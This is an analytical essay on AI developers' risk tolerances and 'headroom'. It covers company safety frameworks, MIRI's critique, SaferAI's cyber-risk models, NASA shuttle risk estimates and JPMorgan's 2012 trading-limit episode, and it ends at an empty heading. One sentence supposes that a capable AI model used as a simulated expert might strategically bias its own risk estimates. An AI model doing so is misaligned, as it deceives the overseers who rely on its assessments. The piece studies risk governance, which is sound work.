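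These limits apply to test results and don't measure the likelihood of a catastrophe. A 1-in-20 answer rate could mean very different risks depending on who is asking and how persistently. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The first limit resembles a key control indicator that is not based on a risk tolerance. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied either number to a specific threat scenario. The other four developers' thresholds were almost entirely qualitative.

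Developers have revised their policies since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes fuller frameworks from the same five companies but notes that they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It also recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. One of the newest policies may therefore contain a number, but none of the versions that either group compared in detail stated an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

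Several companies say they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its process. In a submission published as part of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that it compares risks with defined thresholds and classifies them as within its tolerance, needing mitigation or above its tolerance. Outsiders would need to know the thresholds to calculate headroom.

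Anyone measuring headroom would also need to know which document applies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements and warns that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI could have two headroom figures for one model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the older document by August 2026, so SaferAI's score may soon describe a superseded text. A quarterly headroom figure would also require more frequent assessments than xAI promises. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits to a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year.

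### The charge of unjustified confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) gives a more hostile reading of company policies. It was written for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the series doesn't claim to speak for the whole institute. The paper examines five policies dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set out a process for estimating it.

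Collman and colleagues mainly object that developers guard against a list of particular dangers instead of estimating the total risk. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a developer could justify leaving out a danger by showing that its probability is below some figure, but that poor understanding is a reason for more concern. Similarly, they argue that a test shows only the least a model can do, because users may later get more out of it or the model may hide its abilities. A policy that treats a low score as proof of safety ignores abilities the test may have missed.

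They think developers should estimate the probability of harm even from dangers that nobody has anticipated. A statement like "we estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways we have not anticipated" would be a guess, but a 20% chance and a 0.2% chance call for very different decisions.

Counting the risk from pathways a developer hasn't thought of could overturn its headroom figure. Suppose a developer tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and estimates that the pathways it has studied add up to 1 in 100,000. It appears to have tenfold headroom. If it adds a guess of 1 in 5,000 for pathways it hasn't thought of, the total is about twice the limit. The guess makes up 95% of that total, so better safeguards against known dangers would hardly change the headroom. Leaving the guess out would amount to estimating that risk at zero, which nobody believes, but the developer could publish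 the two parts separately as well as the total.

Collman and colleagues also attribute the missing numbers to incentives. They expect that an honest estimate would look reckless, discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether these companies should exist. Koessler and her co-authors worry that a limit would push companies towards low estimates. In Collman and colleagues' view, the same pressure already pushes companies towards publishing none. If a company did publish a low estimate, critics could at least challenge its assumptions. The MIRI authors accept that people would call the numbers wrong, but say that inviting such criticism is part of the purpose.

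They believe that frontier research is very likely to cause an extinction-level disaster, though many researchers would put the risk far lower. Their objection to the missing numbers doesn't depend on that belief, since a developer that thinks the risk is tiny should find it easier to publish its estimate.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards MIRI's position. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence about a system's risk. The paper calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges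 at each level of capability. The MIRI paper makes a similar point about the limits of understanding, but concludes from it that developers should be prepared to stop.

### Who should choose the number

Collman and colleagues ask what residual risk OpenAI is willing to accept "on humanity's behalf". OpenAI's 2023 policy allowed it to continue developing models that it rated "high" risk even after safeguards. Collman and colleagues treat this as an implicit answer and consider that level of risk far too high.

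Koessler and colleagues argue that a company is badly placed to set its own risk limit because its owners and customers get much of the benefit from a risky model, while the people a catastrophe would harm may be neither. Regulators have more legitimacy to make that trade-off and less to gain from a lenient limit. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and point out that the US aviation regulator, not the manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic failures may happen. Offshore oil operators in Norway set their own limits, which makes them a useful test of this argument.

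Regulators would find it difficult to set a numerical risk limit. They know less than developers about what the models can do, and a limit they can't check may do little. A national regulator also has no mandate from people in other countries, whom a pandemic or a cyberattack could harm just as badly. These problems are reasons for regulators to demand information and work together, but they don't give a company any better claim to set the limit.

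Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own tolerances, consult the public about them and justify any large departure from other industries' norms. They define a tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so a company that measures its headroom against the whole tolerance leaves out the risk its competitors add. If society accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and five developers each adopted that figure as their own limit, all five could stay within it while together creating nearly five times the accepted risk. Someone would have to divide the accepted risk among them, and no developer has the authority to do that for its competitors.

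## Estimating the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks

The examples so far used made-up risk estimates. The most developed attempt to produce real ones for AI comes from SaferAI, which built nine risk models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used these models to estimate how much more damage attackers would do in a year with AI than without it. Cyberattacks are fairly easy to estimate this way because criminals have carried them out for decades and some records exist. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to biological attacks and found too little evidence to support a numerical estimate.

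### How the risk models work

There are too many kinds of cyberattack to model them all, so SaferAI's team sorted them by attacker, target and method. It kept combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past or seemed likely to get worse with AI. Four cybersecurity specialists helped refine the list. The final nine combinations range from phishing by amateurs and ransomware attacks on small companies to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by governments.

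The expected yearly damage in each scenario is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An attacker usually has to get through several stages, such as entering a network and then reaching its valuable parts, so the chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of passing each stage after passing the ones before it. If those chances are 50%, 40% and 25%, the overall chance is 5%.

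The team first estimated these factors for a world without AI, using data from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from before criminals used AI much. A specialist reviewed each baseline. The team then estimated how AI changes each factor. In the invented example below, AI raises the chance of passing the first stage to 56% and the second to 50%, bringing the overall chance to 7%. AI also slightly increases the other factors.

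| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 100 | 120 | ×1.2 | 22% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | ×1.25 | 27% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% | ×1.4 | 40% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | ×1.1 | 11% |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $46.2 million | ×2.31 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but the expected damage more than doubles because the increases multiply. The last column divides the increase among the factors using logarithms, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Murray and colleagues did the same with their results and found that no single factor was the main cause across the nine scenarios.

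Nobody has good measurements of how AI changes these factors in real crime, so the team asked experts to infer the changes from test scores. It used Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. Experts then estimated the chance that attackers would pass a given stage if they had an AI model that could solve every task up to a particular one in the ranking.

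A simulation combines the experts' answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible yearly losses that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the differences between experts.

### What the experts estimated

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of AI ability) for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between these. They then discussed their answers online, in a discussion run by superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events), and made a second round of estimates.

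The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance of passing each stage. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

Some experts seemed to misjudge their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's ought to give a wider range, so the team measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their answers from the group average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert with the lowest correlation was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing with it. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and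 another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

This process takes weeks or months, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. It instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

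A developer could therefore gain a lot of headroom just by replacing its human experts with simulated ones, much as JPMorgan gained room under a trading limit in 2012 by switching estimation models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that such estimates are circular because AI models are helping to assess the danger of AI models. A capable enough model might also bias its answers strategically.

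The best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were even higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both test sets. In the other two scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell for two reasons. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very large losses that had raised the average. This second reason is unrelated to how dangerous AI is, and a developer's headroom could improve in the same way if its assessors became more confident without good reason.

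Murray and colleagues describe all these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The test scores behind them have also quickly become outdated. The best AI model in the study solved 55% of Cybench, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93%. Once AI models can solve nearly everything in a test, their scores can't rise much further, so a risk estimate based on the test would stay flat while the models kept improving.

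Anterola and colleagues instead used a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No AI model released before 2026 had completed it. In the evaluations they cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They point out that 2 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Even measuring one factor directly can therefore leave a nearly 20-fold uncertainty in its value.

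### From yearly damage to residual risk

SaferAI's models estimate expected annual damage, while a risk tolerance usually limits the probability of a severe event. A thousand attacks that each cost $1 million and a 1% chance of one attack that costs $100 billion both give an expected loss of $1 billion, but only the second carries a risk of catastrophe. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that companies' safety frameworks mostly consider single large events, whereas cybercrime causes harm through many small ones. A developer could therefore have plenty of headroom under a limit on catastrophic risk while its models contributed to billions of dollars in ordinary fraud.

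GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters about worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Respondents estimated the probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers produce elite hacking tools. These estimates include the severity, period and probability that headroom requires, but they come from a small pilot survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos.

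SaferAI's estimates also leave out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, because determined users could still get around most protections. To find the residual risk, a developer would have to multiply these estimates by the chance that attackers get the help they want. It would also have to separate the effect of its own models from that of competitors' models.

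Anterola and colleagues tried a version of this calculation. They started from $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage and assumed a figure for the damage that a model able to complete the 32-step attack would add. They set the limit at $1 billion, which California law applies to a single incident, although their estimate is for a whole year. To stay under the limit, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have through a public service.

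The 1.5% depends heavily on the baseline, for which the researchers' source gives a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculated damage is proportional to the baseline, so the permitted access would be about 7.5% at the low end of the range and about 0.75% at the high end. A developer whose safeguards left 3% would have 2.5-fold headroom at the low end and be at four times its limit at the high end. The other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, which they say a mature version would replace with expert estimates and audited measurements. Unrestricted public access to such a model would exceed the limit across the whole range.

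### Which number to compare with the limit

Suppose a developer has estimated the yearly frequency of one kind of catastrophic cyberattack. The developer's risk tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year. The median estimate is 1 in 100,000, the 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000, and the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution.

The chance of being over the limit is easiest to find by counting in factors of ten:

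1. The 95th percentile is two factors of ten above the median. On a bell curve it is always 1.645 standard deviations above, so one standard deviation is 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.22 factors of ten.
2. The limit is one factor of ten above the median, which is 1 ÷ 1.22, or about 0.82 standard deviations.
3. About 20% of a bell curve lies more than 0.82 standard deviations above the middle, so there is about a 20% chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit.

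The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. A factor of ten is 2.303 in natural logarithms, so a standard deviation of 1.216 factors of ten gives a σ of 1.216 × 2.303, or about 2.80, and exp(2.80²/2) is about 50. The mean is therefore about 50 times the median, or about 5 in 10,000, which is five times the limit.

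| Statistic | Estimated yearly frequency | Position against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Tenfold headroom |
| 75th percentile | 1 in 15,000 | 1.5-fold headroom |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 2,800 | 3.6 times the limit |
| Mean | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times the limit |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times the limit |

The median is the least suitable of these because it doesn't depend on how bad the upper half of the distribution is. If the developer's experts revised the 95th percentile to 1 in 10, the median would still show tenfold headroom.

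The mean reflects the whole distribution and gives the overall probability of the catastrophe. NASA used it to set a limit for flights to the International Space Station. Spaceflight Now reported in 2010 that the probability of losing a crew on a 210-day mission was to have a "mean value" of no more than 1 in 270.

The mean depends mostly on the part of the distribution that experts know least about. In this example, the highest 5% of possible frequencies account for 88% of the mean. If the experts put the 95th percentile at 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the mean would fall to about 1 in 10,000, almost exactly the developer's limit. If they put it at 1 in 300, the mean would be 51 times the limit. Few experts could say which of these three percentiles is right. The mean also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Cutting off the distribution above 1 in 100 would reduce the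 mean by more than half, to nearly twice the limit.

The same thing happened in the human experts' estimates for ransomware. The mean was above the middle half of the results, so a median would have looked much more reassuring.

An upper percentile depends less on the extreme end of the curve, but a developer has to choose which percentile to use, and the table shows how much that choice can affect the result. The choice should depend on what the estimate is for. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk limit may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, while a rough estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first.

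The best option is probably to calculate headroom from the mean and publish the chance of being over the limit next to it. From "five times over the limit on average, with a 20% chance of being over", a reader can see that the developer is most likely within its limit but that the exceptions could be very bad. Verbal ratings, such as those in Anthropic's Risk Reports of 2026, do not allow any of these comparisons.

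### How NASA's estimates turned out

Jackson and colleagues note that estimates like these are hard to check because only real catastrophes, which the risk models are meant to prevent, could show whether the models are accurate. Spaceflight has a longer record. NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about 1 in 68 flights.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper with a co-author at NASA headquarters, collected the estimates that analysts had made over the years:

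| Date of estimate | Estimated chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Between 1 in 90 and 1 in 61 |

If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 on every flight, the highest risk in the 1982 range, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than 1%. The 1982 estimate rested on engineering judgement. The 1983 analysts made more use of data and came much closer to the actual loss rate, but a decision-maker at the time would have had two professional estimates that differed by a factor of up to almost 300.

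NASA analysts later used what was learned from the accidents to calculate the risk of each launch, which was about 1 in 12 for the first flight. If NASA had applied a limit of 1 in 270 to the early shuttle, the 1982 estimate would have shown between 3.7-fold and 37-fold headroom. According to the later analysis, the real risk was more than 22 times that limit.

The early shuttle flights gave little warning of the risk. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last flight, and even at a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, there is about a one-in-eight chance of 24 flights without a loss. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the underestimates largely to overconfidence after these successes, along with poor checking of engineering models. Engineers knew that the seals on the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could hit the orbiter, but they badly underestimated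 how much these dangers mattered. An AI developer that has released 20 models without a catastrophe has similarly weak evidence that the next release is safe.

At least once, a headroom figure based on the estimates of the time would also have improved just as the shuttle was becoming more dangerous. The 1998 estimate of the shuttle's risk was a little over half the 1995 estimate. But in late 1998, NASA changed how it applied the foam to comply with a rule against using Freon, which unexpectedly increased the number of debris strikes. The later analysis found that this had raised the total risk by about 80%.

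Benjamin and colleagues also concluded that the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found just before Challenger's last flight, had NASA carried one out, and about three times before the 87th flight. They therefore recommend an allowance for dangers that analysts miss or underestimate. A fivefold allowance would shrink an AI developer's tenfold headroom to twofold. The right allowance for AI could well be larger, since the shuttle's designers were working with fairly mature technology and had tested the new parts extensively.

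NASA set a loss-of-crew limit of 1 in 270 for the shuttle's successors and then measured them against it. In *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*, a Space.com article, a member of NASA's safety panel said both contractors, Boeing and SpaceX, were struggling to meet the limit. NASASpaceflight's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (2015) quotes the panel's explanation that NASA had assigned part of the requirement to the contractors and part to its own programme. The programme could help close the gap with measures such as inspections in orbit and shorter missions, though the panel warned that some of these carried their own risks. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) records a change to the loss-of-crew value and to how it is verified.

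By March 2020 NASA had documented that SpaceX met the requirement in its contract, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two months later, just before the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon, NASA told Business Insider (2020) that the flight had an estimated 1 in 276 chance of killing the crew. Compared with the limit of 1 in 270, that is headroom of about 1.02-fold. Nobody can estimate the risk of a new spacecraft to within 2%, so the estimate can't really show whether Crew Dragon met the limit. If the estimate had been too low by a factor of five, as the shuttle's was, the real risk would have been about 1 in 55.

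An estimate can end up just inside a limit because engineers kept improving the design until it passed, which is the purpose of a limit, or because analysts kept revising their assumptions until it passed. An outsider can't tell which happened from the final estimate and the limit alone, and would need to see the earlier estimates and the reason for each change.

### Scenarios nobody modelled

Unlike the shuttle's analysts, who knew that foam could come loose, an AI developer also has to worry about attacks that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues say that their method can't handle an entirely new kind of AI-enabled attack, because there would be no baseline to start from. They also had to define their nine scenarios narrowly enough to estimate, so the total doesn't represent all cyber risk. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop concluded that many current methods may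 in effect produce a lower bound on risk. Headroom calculated from a lower bound on risk is an upper bound on the real headroom, whereas a safety measure should err towards underestimating it.

One remedy is to put more effort into imagining disasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already estimate the cost of some imagined disasters. In 2024 the federal terrorism insurance programme gave them a detailed description of a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and asked what they would have to pay.

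Separating the writers from the underwriters should help. Writers might avoid strange ideas if they had to defend a probability, and underwriters might find a story too convincing if they had invented it. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to correct some fears, because a vague danger can look less likely once someone has to describe each step.

A developer that reports headroom, though, has a reason not to search hard for new risk scenarios. Each one with a real chance of happening raises the estimated risk and reduces headroom, even though the actual risk hasn't changed. A developer whose team is bad at finding scenarios would look safer than one whose team is good at it. Outsiders can partly correct for this if the developer publishes its list of scenarios and reports each addition as a correction to earlier estimates. A regulator could also give every developer the same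 starting list.

### Whether it helps to split the question

SaferAI's approach assumes that experts can answer several narrow questions better than one broad one. A developer could instead describe its AI model to the experts and ask them to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack.

Splitting the question lets an outsider check each step and shows which stages hold attackers back, and so where better tests or safeguards would help most. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert estimates in assessing power plants. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can test a plant's pumps and valves separately, and because attackers, unlike pumps and valves, adapt when defences improve.

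Splitting the question makes the total more accurate only if the narrow answers are sufficiently more accurate than a direct answer. Suppose experts are typically wrong by a factor of three on each of the four factors. If their errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 3^√4, or nine. If all the errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. Splitting then helps only if direct answers would typically be wrong by more than a factor of nine, and possibly much more.

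The stages of an attack also tend to become easier together, since an AI model that writes good malware is probably good at avoiding detection too. Multiplying the average chances for each stage therefore underestimates the risk. Suppose an attack has four stages, and experts think it equally likely that AI gives attackers an 80% chance at each of the four stages or a 20% chance at each. The average for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about a 6% chance of success. But the overall chance is 41% in the first case and almost zero in the second, so the correct average is about 21%, more than three times as high.

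Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing all the values in each simulation from the same expert and by linking the stages to test scores. Modelling the remaining connections would be laborious. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Experts would have to estimate those relationships too, with even less evidence. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justified much more detail, which could make the results look more precise than they are.

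A list of stages can also leave out how people react. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more criminals will take it up, and if losses rise, companies will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models hold defences constant. Experts who answer the broad question can account for these reactions, but each may be imagining a different situation, and nobody else can see how they reached their number.

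A developer could use both methods, asking one panel about the stages and a separate panel about the total, and publish both answers. If the first panel's answers came to 1 in 100,000 a year and the second panel estimated 1 in 2,000, a developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would know that its tenfold headroom depended on dividing the question into stages.

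## JPMorgan's 2012 trading limits

An organisation that controls both its risk limit and its risk estimate can restore lost headroom without becoming safer. JPMorgan Chase did this in January 2012, after one of its units exceeded a trading limit. Within about two weeks, the bank temporarily raised a limit and then adopted a new model that roughly halved the unit's estimated risk. The unit later lost about $6.2 billion.

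The unit was the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely it seems that companies will repay their debts. One trader, Bruno Iksil, built positions so large that the press called him the London Whale.

The limit applied to value at risk (VaR), an estimate, based on past price movements, of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed over a set period. JPMorgan's published measure used a one-day period and a 95% confidence level, so a VaR of $95 million meant the bank expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

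Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. A task force of the bank's managers reported in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the task force's investigation an "inside job" and noted that its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched his own earlier conclusions. A board committee with its own lawyers agreed with the task force, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US markets regulator. The task force is more believable on the spreadsheet errors, because it had no reason to invent mistakes that embarrassed the bank.

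### How the headroom came back

The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. According to the Senate report, the bank exceeded its overall limit on each day from 16 to 19 January, mainly because of the CIO. On 20 January Dimon and other executives received notice of the breach and, in the same message, of a new model that would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. This implies a VaR of about $102 million under the old model. A few days later Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million.

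The new model took effect on 30 January. By then the CIO's VaR had reached $132 million under the old model, compared with $66 million under the new one. The table uses the CIO's usual limit throughout, ignoring temporary increases to it.

| | Limit | Estimated VaR | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bank, 16–19 January | $125m | Above $125m | Below zero |
| Whole bank, after the limit rose | $140m | Unaffected by the increase | $15m more than under the old limit |
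| CIO, 18 January, old model | $95m | About $102m | −$7m |
| CIO, late January, old model | $95m | $132m | −$37m |
| CIO, 30 January, new model | $95m | $66m | $29m |
| CIO, first-quarter average, new model | $95m | $67m | $28m |
| CIO, first-quarter average, old model | $95m | $129m | −$34m |

The Senate report found that the credit portfolio tripled over the same quarter, from a net $51 billion at the end of December to $157 billion at the end of March. Someone watching only the reported headroom would have seen a problem appear in January and then go away.

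The bank itself reported the quarterly averages in the last two rows. In April it gave the figure as $67 million. On 10 May, when Dimon announced trading losses of about $2 billion, it returned to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012).

The restored headroom may also have encouraged the traders to take more risk. David Hendler, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, suggested this in Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012), and the Senate report says the new model enabled riskier trading. The extra headroom can't fully explain their risk-taking, because the positions had already grown enough to cause a breach before the model changed.

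### Choice, error and approval

The bank raised the limit deliberately, and it knew beforehand that the new model would lower the estimate. The Senate report and the bank disagree about why the bank changed the model. The Senate report says that the bank adopted the new model hurriedly while the CIO was in breach, and that this ended the breach. The bank says that CIO staff thought the old model overstated risk and had begun work on a replacement in 2011, well before January's breach. When Dimon announced the losses, he described the change as routine, saying "There are constant changes and updates to models," according to Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan’s Trading Debacle*.

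Both accounts could be true. The Senate report accepts that the bank's analysts considered the old model too conservative, and people can sincerely believe a conclusion that also benefits them. The timing is harder to defend. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, explains that the bank raised the limit because it expected a lower VaR. The increase gave the bank time to finish a new model, whereas a temporary increase would normally give traders time to reduce their positions.

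The errors were in how the bank ran the new model, which relied on a chain of spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported the task force's finding that a mistake in one formula lowered the VaR. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* adds that some inputs were out of date and that nobody had checked the formulae properly.

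Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous online case study, traces the mistake to a formula for relative price changes, which divided by the sum of the old and new prices instead of their average. Suppose a credit derivative's price rises from 100 to 110. The change is 10 and the average price is 105, so the relative change is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. Dividing by the sum gives 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. Since the sum is always twice the average, the mistake halved every price change the formula measured.

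Halving all the price movements in a simple portfolio halves its VaR. Doubling the new model's $66 million gives $132 million, the same figure the old model had shown. The match may be partly luck, because derivatives don't always respond in proportion to price movements and the two models differed in other ways. Still, without the mistake, the new model might have given the CIO little or no extra headroom.

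Both investigations treated the formula as a mistake, not sabotage. But a bank is more likely to notice a mistake that raises its reported risk than one that lowers it. If the formula had doubled the price movements, the CIO's VaR would have been several times its limit, and somebody would surely have checked the spreadsheet that day. The actual result ended a breach of the limit, so nobody had much reason to check it.

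A model review group separate from the CIO approved the model under the bank's approval procedure, so the traders did not secretly replace the official figures. The Senate report adds that the bank should also have obtained approval from its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but did not. *Case 088* is a weak source for disputed facts, but it makes a good point that the internal reviewers considered whether the method was defensible and gave too little weight to the fact that it would make the proposing unit's own positions look safer.

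### The checks that failed

The review group was formally independent, but the model's developer and the unit's risk managers were less so. The developer worked for the CIO and, according to the task force, had never built a VaR model before. The trade magazine CFO, summarising the task force's findings, reports that the unit's risk committee seldom met and that some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the unit's practices. The unit's chief risk officer had started early in 2012 and was still learning the job as the traders built their positions.

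Comparing the model with actual losses could have exposed the error. Losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on 5% of days, or about 3 days out of 60. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, halving the VaR moves it from 1.645 standard deviations to 0.82, which losses exceed on about 21% of days, or about 12 out of 60. A few months of trading would usually be enough to detect that difference.

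This test needs honest loss figures, which the CIO didn't supply. Its traders had valued their positions too favourably, and the bank later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. An AI developer has no such test for catastrophes, so a mistake that halved its estimated risk could go unnoticed for years.

Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which quotes the Senate report at length, records that the bank regarded its risk limits as "guidelines and red flags". Exceeding the VaR limit did not require anyone to sell. Dimon told the subcommittee that a breach was supposed to prompt discussion, not automatically halt trading. The subcommittee found few emails, messages or calls asking whether the CIO's strategy made sense, even as its VaR rose. It counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's various risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

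The bank's rule had some justification, because selling a huge position quickly can cause the very losses that a limit is meant to prevent. It failed because the discussion after a breach could end with a higher limit and a model that gave lower risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues' proposal for AI, in which an estimate above the limit starts a review, has the same weakness unless someone is required to record the review and its outcome.

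One limit did change what the traders did. It capped how much the portfolio would lose if credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand for lending to riskier borrowers, widened by 10%. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), the head of the CIO learned on 23 March that the portfolio had breached this limit the day before, and immediately halted its trading. The bank still held its existing positions, however, and most of the eventual loss came later.

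A correct VaR would have been a better warning than the faulty one, but still a poor guide to the size of the loss. It covers one day and doesn't show how bad the worst days could be. Will Rhode of the consultancy TABB Group told Institutional Investor that VaR also fails to account for liquidity, or how easily a bank can sell what it holds. The CIO held so much of some derivatives that it couldn't sell quickly without moving the price against itself. Another of the bank's measures, which estimated losses over a year, came much closer to the actual loss. According to the Senate report, this measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion in late February, but a CIO risk manager dismissed its results as "garbage".

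The board approved remedies for several of these failures. Its risk committee would receive more systematic reports on model approvals, the setting of significant limits and responses to breaches, according to the *Form 8-K*. Directors who see all three together have a fair chance of noticing when a new model is introduced during a breach. The board also halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million. Regulators in the United States and Britain later fined the bank a total of $920 million.

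### Reporting the old and new estimates together

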